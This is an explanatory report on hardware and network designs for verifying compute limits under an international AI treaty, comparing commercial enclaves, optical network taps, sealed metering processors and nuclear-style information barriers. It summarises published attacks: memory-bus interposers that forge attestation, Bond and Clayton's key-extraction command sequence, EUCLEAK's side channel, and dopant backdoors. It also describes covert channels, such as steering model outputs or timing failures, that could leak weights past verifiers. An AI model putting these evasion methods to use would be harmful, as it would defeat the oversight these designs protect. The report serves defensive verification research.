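Most of the software attacks that forged attestation worked on only one vendor's chips. Foreshadow affected Intel, and the attacks on the Infinity Fabric affected AMD. Some other software attacks worked on more than one vendor's chips, such as Heckler, which broke into virtual machines on both Intel and AMD.

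Attacks on the memory bus are much less selective. Battering RAM worked against SGX and SEV-SNP, and TEE.fail extracted keys on both Intel and AMD servers. Schneier quotes a description of TEE.fail as defeating the latest protections from "all three chipmakers". The third is Nvidia, because the stolen Intel key also helped to pass its attestation. Sakurai traces both attacks to deterministic memory encryption and considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for robust hardware fixes.

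c is therefore close to 1 for a prover that can install an interposer, and a second vendor adds little. If the prover cannot reach the memory bus, c may be small enough to justify a second vendor. Nvidia's GPUs rely on an enclave on an Intel or AMD processor, so Nvidia would not count as an independent third vendor. An order from the American government could also compromise all three.

Three different companies guard Signal's enclaves, so an employee who put an interposer in Google's servers would not reach Microsoft's or Amazon's. A treaty would lack this advantage if the prover owned all the machines, because it could attack them all. A treaty could instead place some of the enclaves abroad and require them to sign the log of declarations jointly. This would protect the log from later changes, but the foreign enclaves could not check whether an entry was true when the prover submitted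 it.

The same arrangement could also help ensure that stored data is current. Signal's servers store a count of how many times someone has guessed a PIN, and an attacker could restore an old count by replaying memory. Each group of servers therefore keeps several copies, and the count stays correct even if an attacker rolls back two of them. A treaty could protect a running total of chip-hours the same way, without new memory hardware.

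Requiring enclaves from several vendors to work at the same time makes a system less reliable. Signal's system needs all three groups of enclaves to be working before a user can recover a key. In a treaty where a missing report counts against the prover, one vendor's outage could look like a violation.

### Evidence from outside the processors

Cankaya's working paper proposes a design in which the two states do not have to trust any of the same chips. It works as follows:

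1. The prover groups its AI servers into units, perhaps of a few hundred chips each. A unit can communicate with the outside only through monitored optical fibres.
2. A network tap on each fibre copies the traffic, computes hashes of it and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Each hash is a commitment, because the prover cannot later produce different data that matches it.
3. A splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The prover computes the same hashes and confirms that the tap has revealed nothing else.
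4. The prover stores the original traffic, with a list of which job each group of hashes belongs to.
5. The verifier later chooses some hashes at random. It sends its choices over a one-way link to an isolated auditing room inside the prover's data centre.
6. The prover supplies the matching data. At least three small computer clusters check it against the hashes and rerun the job. The prover trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last.
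7. If the clusters agree, they release a short verdict to both sides.

This would avoid the mutually trusted data centre that Scher and Thiergart called a tall order. Both sides would need to trust only simple optical parts. A splitter can be just two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. A one-way link can have only a laser at one end and only a receiver at the other.

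Rerunning AI jobs takes fast chips, which are too complicated for either side to vet completely. Cankaya proposes that a small trusted computer in each cluster send the inputs to a fast chip but withhold the prover's claimed result, so that a compromised chip cannot simply repeat it. The small computer then compares the chip's result with the claimed one.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) develops the tap in more detail. A prover might hide messages in the timing of network packets or in unused parts of their headers. The paper's device overwrites the unused parts, using random numbers that both sides help generate, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.

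The largest remaining leak is in the AI model's answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prover could steer those choices to encode a secret. Rerunning the job limits this leak to about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one). A data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could still leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. At the same rate per chip, the 10,000-GPU data centre would need 46 days.

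If the auditing room could reproduce every answer exactly, this leak would nearly disappear. Cankaya argues that it can if the prover records details such as the chip type, the software versions and how many requests it processed together. A treaty would then have to require those records from the start.

### Problems with the low-trust design

Nobody has yet built and tested the complete system. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, but not in buildings owned by a state that wants to defeat the taps. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

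The auditing room creates a risk for an honest prover because the verifier's computers inside it handle the prover's model weights and customer data, and even a few leaked bits could matter. A dishonest verifier could leak one bit at a time by making its cluster disagree on purpose, since the missing verdict is a signal. Cankaya therefore proposes an agreed limit on such faults and an investigation if the faults exceed that limit.

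False alarms may be harder to handle. Aumann and Lindell require a protocol to announce cheating only when somebody has really cheated, but a failed check in a data centre could also come from a software bug or a damaged bit of memory. If such faults spoiled one check in 1,000, a verifier making 3,000 checks a day would get an average of three false alarms a day, and none on only about 5% of days. A prover that broke the rules in 0.1% of its jobs would add about three genuine alarms a day. The verifier could notice the increase within weeks, but only if it already knew the normal rate of false alarms.

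The prover could also pass off deliberate interruptions as ordinary failures. Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, based on Meta's experience of training a large model. That is about 96 a day for 200,000 GPUs, or five a day for 10,000. A prover with 200,000 GPUs could choose when answers break off and so send out about a kilobit a day without exceeding the normal failure rate, which is enough for a short message but far too little for model weights.

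The treaty will probably collapse if the verifier treats every fault as cheating, but if it excuses them all, the prover can cheat and blame the equipment. Cankaya proposes testing the system to learn its usual faults and agreeing beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, which would have to end with a finding of either technical error or deliberate cheating. The working paper does not say how two hostile states would reach that finding.

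### Guards, seals and keys

The low-trust design avoids shared chips by relying heavily on physical security. Cankaya proposes continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, the cables to the taps, and the outer perimeter. Sensors would listen for radio or sound signals from the servers and send the verifier only an alarm. Inspectors would randomly check the optical parts and any seals. The prover could require inspection teams to include people from different backgrounds, so that team members watch one another.

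The same precautions would make enclaves more useful, because they keep the prover away from the memory bus and so reduce c. But the layers of verification would then share a weakness. If the prover got a technician past the guards, the technician might be able to install an interposer, bypass a tap and replace a seal on the same visit.

Inspectors could check a random sample of the seals. The example data centre has 1,250 servers. If 12 of them contained interposers, inspectors who opened 300 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only one server contained an interposer, the chance would be 24%. An attacker needs only one such server to steal a key, so the treaty also has to limit what a single key can unlock.

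*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that WireTap's discoverers used a forged report to get the seed for Secret Network's shared secrets, then advised networks to restrict who can join as a trusted machine. A treaty verifier could accept only machines that inspectors had registered, and give each machine a separate key that opened only its own records. Someone who stole one key could then expose or falsify the records of one server instead of 1,250 servers.

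Replacing the keys regularly would add little protection while the prover controlled a broken enclave, because that enclave would receive each new key too. For evaluations, the verifier could send each machine only the test questions it needs and never reuse those questions. Model weights are harder to divide because the machine running the model needs all or a large part of them. Their owner has good reason to keep them on its own premises, and Cankaya's auditing room allows this.

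### Work that nobody declared

Even perfect enclaves would leave the completeness gap, since a second virtual machine need never send a report. In Gloria Z's example, 1% of 10,000 GPUs could reach MIRI's strict limit of 10²⁴ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Extending the calculation to other shares shows how accurate the verifier's accounting has to be:

| Share of the data centre in secret use | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
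|---|---|
| 100% | 28 hours |
| 10% | 12 days |
| 1% | 116 days |
| 0.1% | 3.2 years |

To keep secret work below the limit for a year, the verifier would have to account for all but about 0.3% of the computing. The verifier has slightly more leeway because real training runs do not use chips at full speed, but a prover could reduce that leeway by combining unused capacity from several data centres.

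Network taps help with this gap because they record all the traffic crossing the boundary, including traffic from machines that never report. If some hashes match no declared job, the verifier can ask what they were. However, a secret training run might send almost no traffic across the boundary until it finished. Taps make it hard to remove the resulting model, but they do not directly prevent the training, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge. The prover could use the model inside the boundary and send out only a few valuable answers.

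Other measurements could reveal what work the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes taps on the links between servers and, as a separate layer, sensors that measure the chips' power use and other physical signals. The verifier would look for declared jobs that ran more slowly than they should, or chips that drew more power than their declared work required. A stolen attestation key would not defeat either test, because neither relies on an enclave's report.

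Power measurements alone probably could not detect a 0.3% discrepancy. If each GPU and its share of the server drew one kilowatt, the data centre would use ten megawatts and the secret work about 30 kilowatts. Ordinary changes in demand could easily hide a difference that small. Gloria Z expects training and inference (running a finished model) to produce different patterns of power use and network traffic, but is unsure how much detail these signals can provide.

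The verifier could also test what the servers hold in memory. Cankaya describes filling all of a unit's memory with random data and then asking for pieces of it at unpredictable times. A server that had kept a secret model would have no room for all the random data and would have to fetch some from elsewhere. Reading a server's own memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell the two apart. Filling a unit's main memory would take tens of minutes, and the unit could do no other work during that time, so the verifier would run this test only occasionally.

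Another approach is to make secret training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links outside. The slow links could carry a model's answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could check these connections without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart warn that better algorithms and methods for training across slow links could weaken the restriction.

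None of these measures applies to a data centre the verifier does not know about. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared computing from the scope of their design, so a treaty would need a separate way to track chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips, from manufacture until destruction.

This would be demanding. Suppose a state has bought a million AI chips. By the sampling formula, if inspectors ask to see 3,000 at random and find them all, they can rule out that more than about 1,000 are missing. A thousand chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, while 100 chips would need 116 days. To lower the possible number missing to 100, inspectors would have to ask for 30,000 chips and find them all. They would also need a complete list of chips from the factories, because a chip left off the list could never be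 sampled.

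## Purpose-built secure hardware or commercial enclaves

Network taps, seals and random sampling all rely on some device to do the checking, and both states need a reason to trust it. Some proposals would use the enclaves that Intel, AMD and Nvidia already sell, while others would build special hardware for the treaty. A third approach is to try to do without a complicated chip, on the assumption that rival states will never both trust one.

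### Using what companies already buy

Gloria Z argues for commercial enclaves. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the company Tinfoil have designed AI services around confidential virtual machines to prove to users that nobody at the company can read their conversations. The user's app checks the enclave's attestation report before it sends anything, and a treaty inspector would do much the same. Governments would only have to add their own checks to a system that companies had already paid for.

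Commercial enclaves are also available now. Ansari cites an estimate that usage meters built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Anyone can buy a commercial chip and attack it, which is how researchers found the flaws in Intel's and AMD's designs. A device made only for a treaty might have just as many flaws, with far fewer people looking for them.

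The weakness of this approach is that ordinary customers do not need protection from a state. Gloria Z concedes that a company gains little from making its service withstand extreme adversaries. Intel's and AMD's refusal to defend against cheap interposers supports this.

### A metering processor in a sealed box

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding new hardware to every AI chip. Their design, called FlexHEG, would work as follows:

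1. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a small separate processor whose design is public.
2. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can encrypt, record or block it.
3. The processor counts the operations behind each intermediate result and sends the count to the next chip along with the result. The final count gives the size of the whole training run.
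4. If a training run would exceed the agreed limit, the processor stops it.
5. Sensors detect any attempt to open the enclosure. The device then erases its secrets and permanently disables the AI chip, for example by blowing tiny fuses inside it.

The processor would accept new rules only if an agreed number of parties had signed them.

FlexHEG would address two problems that commercial enclaves do not solve. Its memory is inside the enclosure, so a prover could not simply plug in an interposer. The processor would also count all the work on the chip, including work in a second virtual machine that never sends a report.

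However, the engineering is unproven. In 2024 the team was building a demonstration device for less than $5,000, but did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. Ansari calls the added processor a single point of failure and notes that nobody has published how much it would slow the AI chip.

Cooling is another difficulty, because the heat has to escape through a sealed wall. For a flat wall, the temperature difference between the two sides is

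ΔT = qL/(kA)

Here q is the heat flow, L is the wall's thickness, A is its area and k measures how well the material conducts heat. Petrie and colleagues calculate that 700 watts from a chip of 820 square millimetres, passing through two centimetres of copper, creates a temperature difference of 42°C. With the outside at 20°C, the chip would run at 62°C, which is acceptable. But the wall also has to work with tamper sensors, and high temperatures may upset their calibration.

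Repairs could be harder. At the failure rate cited earlier, the 10,000-GPU data centre would have about five unexpected hardware failures a day. Some would need only a restart, but a technician could not open an enclosure to replace a part without destroying the chip.

An enclosure that holds several GPUs would be quicker to design, but an attacker would gain more GPUs by defeating it. Suppose it costs $1 million to defeat one enclosure, and a prover wants 100 GPUs for secret training. If each GPU has its own enclosure, the prover has to spend $100 million. If each enclosure holds eight GPUs, the prover has to defeat only 13, for $13 million. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it might be enough to make tampering too expensive to be worthwhile, but a major power could afford either sum.

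In the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues favour special hardware with a narrower purpose. They describe installing single-purpose verification devices in data centres and building one data centre that both sides have checked. That shared centre would run sensitive computations, such as evaluations, without revealing either side's secrets. A device that does one job can be simpler than FlexHEG's processor, and the AI chips can stay as they are. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The proposal still depends on both sides being able to check the shared centre's chips.

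### Hardware built to resist its holder

For decades, banks have used hardware security modules, small sealed computers that let their owners use secret keys without being able to read them. IBM's 4758, introduced in the late 1990s, wrapped its circuits in a mesh of fine conductors and erased its keys if someone broke the mesh. It was the first device to reach level 4, the highest level of the US government's standard for such modules. Petrie and colleagues report that IBM and Private Machines were selling level 4 devices in 2024. They judge from published research that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but they do not know whether a state could do it or what it would cost per device.

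In the best-known attack on the 4758, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys in 2001 without breaching the enclosure, by sending permitted commands to the banking software that ran on it. The software still supported DES, an old cipher with 2⁵⁶ possible keys. An insider with permission to enter part of a key could make the module create thousands of DES keys and encrypt the same test value with each one. The insider could then try keys on separate equipment until one matched any of the results. If the module makes 16,384 keys, or 2¹⁴, the search takes about 2⁴² guesses instead of 2⁵⁶. A circuit board costing about $1,000 could do that in a few days. That key then let the insider make the module export its stronger keys in a form the insider could decrypt.

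IBM fixed the flaw by changing the software. The level 4 certificate had covered the hardware and its basic firmware, but not the banking software. FlexHEG's processor could have a similar weakness in its software even if its enclosure resisted tampering. The processor would have to support many kinds of rules and accept new ones later, which would give an attacker more commands to combine.

Smart cards and TPMs have to resist attacks by their holders without a large enclosure or a battery. Infineon made the chip that Tarnovsky opened in 2010, and it also made the chips attacked in EUCLEAK, which Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab published in 2024. Roche extracted a private key from a YubiKey, a small device that people use to log in to websites. One step in Infineon's ECDSA code took a slightly different time depending on each signature's secret nonce. Roche measured the difference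 from the chip's electromagnetic emissions and used it to recover the key.

The equipment cost around $11,000, and the attacker needed the YubiKey for only a few minutes to take the measurements. According to Roche, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level security certifications. Owners of affected YubiKeys could not install a fix because the firmware cannot be updated.

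Security modules still have a better public record than commercial enclaves, since nobody has published a routine way to open the best ones. This may be partly because they are expensive and few researchers have tried.

### Physical protection that customers will pay for

AMD's announcement of tamper-resistant chips in November 2026 suggests that the market will sometimes pay for stronger physical protection. The chips belong to its Versal line, which customers can reconfigure for particular tasks. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and finance as the target markets.

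The new design protects the back of the chip from attacks such as optical probing, which uses light to read signals inside the silicon. Researchers had used optical probing on AMD's older 7-Series chips. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* treats one such attack as outside the threat model and advises customers at higher risk to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responding enclosures. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) treats another attack as outside the threat model too.

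On the new chips, AMD bonds a second piece of silicon containing sensors over the whole back of the main one. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, the chip will not start if someone removes or tampers with this layer. AMD has also added a second type of glitch detector, which helps catch voltage glitches on two power supplies at once. This detector could make attacks like the one on AMD's secure processor harder.

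These chips might suit a network tap or a device that keeps the log of declarations. The largest can perform up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations a second, little more than a third of the rate assumed for each GPU in the example data centre. The protective layer does not cover wires to external memory, so a treaty device would have to keep its secrets on the chip or put the memory in an enclosure too. AMD expects the first samples in the second half of 2027 and full production in the first half of 2028, so outsiders have not yet been able to test its claims.

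### Why a clean chip is hard to prove

The low-trust design described earlier doesn't require both sides to trust any complicated chip. The best argument for this approach is that tests can show that a chip does its job but can't rule out that it also does something else. A backdoor might respond only to one secret 128-bit number, and a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

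Examining the circuit may not reveal a backdoor either. Manufacturers control how a transistor behaves by adding traces of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed that changing the dopants in a few transistors could permanently fix part of a circuit's output at 0 or 1. The wiring and the number of transistors stay the same, so ordinary images of the chip still match the design.

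Becker and colleagues worked out how to do this to Intel's random number generator. The altered generator would still produce 128-bit numbers and pass its built-in test, but an attacker who knew about the change might have to try only 2³² possibilities (about four billion), which an ordinary computer can do quickly. If a chip created its attestation key with this generator, whoever had altered the factory process could work out the key without touching the chip.

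Another team later showed that an electron microscope can detect such changes, but only after someone has stripped away the chip's upper layers. Inspectors could therefore check a sample of chips by destroying them, but could not check the chip they planned to use. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) state in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that current techniques cannot rule out hidden logic among millions of transistors, even when features are relatively large, at about 50 nanometres across. Modern AI chips have billions of transistors and much smaller features.

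### What nuclear inspectors needed

Kowitt and colleagues worked on a similar problem in nuclear arms control. To confirm that a warhead is real before a state dismantles it, inspectors can measure its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets about its design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement and shows only whether the object passes. The warhead's owner must be sure the device leaks nothing else, and the inspector must be sure it has no hidden switch that lets a fake pass.

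Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, found that no device had satisfied both sides after almost thirty years of research. Designers had recommended simplicity but seldom achieved it. One American system used five computers, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP. Britain and Norway built two prototypes from a jointly agreed design in 2009, one in each country, according to a UK government presentation (2012). A later version had public software and circuit diagrams but still used a modern microcontroller.

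Kütt and Glaser instead used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped the whole circuit from photographs. The processor was designed in the 1970s, so it is very unlikely to contain a backdoor meant to defeat a measurement that nobody had yet planned.

The device sorts gamma rays into 12 energy bands and compares the counts with those from a trusted reference object. It calculates

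χ² = Σ (M − T)²/T

M is the measured count in each band, T is the reference count, and Σ means the sum over all 12 bands. A band that should have 100 counts but has 130 adds 30²/100, or 9, to the total. A high total means the object does not match the reference. Kütt and Glaser tested a valid object and a slightly altered one 150 times each. The two objects' scores were clearly different, and each measurement took two to three minutes.

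Kowitt and colleagues built a device with no processor. It has about 500 separate electronic parts, such as resistors and single transistors, and only 15 of them handle the sensitive signal. Inspectors could X-ray each part or cut some open. The device distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. But Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still swap a part during manufacture or shipping, and they have not yet developed a procedure for certifying the device.

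Others have tried to avoid trusted electronics in the sensor. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, point out that an attacker can alter hardware below the transistor level. They designed a passive sensor whose material produces trustworthy data without a chip to sign the results.

States have accepted commercial electronics for simpler measurements. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It allowed inspectors to take only simple neutron counts, which they did with commercial counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. This suggests that states may not need proof that a device is uncompromised if it makes a simple measurement and collects almost no information. An AI evaluation involves test questions and model weights, so it is closer to the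 warhead measurements that states never agreed on.

### Open designs and machine-checked proofs

If the shared device has to be a chip, publishing its design would at least let both sides look for flaws. OpenTitan, a project Google helped start, publishes a complete design for a small security chip. Caliptra, backed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a block that chipmakers can build into larger processors to measure firmware and sign attestation reports. Gloria Z was pessimistic about open designs until companies began to support these projects, and notes that some Chromebooks already contain open security hardware. According to Ansari, Petrie and colleagues recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra for FlexHEG's processor.

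An open design would make a flaw like EUCLEAK easier to find because researchers would not have to reverse-engineer the chip first. It would not show that the factory had followed the design, and a dopant change made during manufacturing would not appear in the published files. If an open block such as Caliptra is part of a closed processor, the verifier could inspect how the block signs a report but not whether the rest of the chip gives it the right measurement.

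Mathematical proof can give stronger assurance about small programs. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. The proof shows that the code does what its specification requires for every possible input. Such proofs used to take teams of experts years, but AI systems can now write many of them. A treaty could therefore reasonably require them for more of its software.

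The seL4 proof assumes that the processor works correctly, so its guarantees do not apply during a voltage glitch. A proof's specification can also be wrong. The 4758's commands worked largely as IBM intended, so proving that each one matched its description would probably have missed Bond and Clayton's attack. To catch it, the proof would have needed to show that no sequence of commands could reveal a key.

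### What the choice depends on

Much depends on how small the shared part can be:

| Device | Size | What inspectors can check |
|---|---|---|
| Kowitt and colleagues' information barrier | About 500 separate parts | Each part, by X-ray or by cutting it open |
| 6502 processor | 4,237 transistors | The whole circuit, against a public map |
| One embedded usage meter for an AI chip | Under 40,000 transistors, repeated 10,000 times | The design, if published, and destroyed samples |
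| Nvidia H100 GPU | 80 billion transistors | Very little |

Petrie also proposes the usage meter in the table. Ansari estimates that 10,000 of these small blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker might have to disable many of them, but no sealed boundary would protect them.

The 1970s processor in Kütt and Glaser's device could not keep up with a data centre's traffic. The device takes 50 microseconds to record one radiation pulse, and in that time a 400-gigabit network link carries 2.5 megabytes. But the processor could easily compare two 32-byte hashes and light a lamp if they match. The hardware that the states share can therefore be very simple if each state does the heavy computing on its own machines. FlexHEG needs much more shared hardware because it has to follow everything the AI chip does.

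Commercial enclaves currently have the advantage of more public testing. A purpose-built device could catch up if the parties published its design, sold it to anyone and paid people to attack it for several years before relying on it. EUCLEAK is a good reason not to depend on confidential certification instead. The design would also attract more researchers if it were used in ordinary products than if it existed only in treaty data centres.

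The parties also have to decide who makes the hardware, since China may not accept a single American vendor. Alternatively, each state could build its own device from an agreed design and the two could compare results, as in Britain and Norway's approach. That makes it harder for either side to falsify a result, but the prover still has to stop the verifier's device from leaking secrets.

The choice of hardware may depend most on who guards it. If inspectors can keep the prover away from the memory bus, the parties can start with commercial enclaves instead of waiting for new chips. If the prover refuses inspectors, a tamper-responding enclosure is the only one of these options that might protect a device in the prover's building. Petrie and colleagues suggest random inspections as an added safeguard even for sealed devices, because there may be no warning if a state has secretly learned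 to defeat the enclosure.
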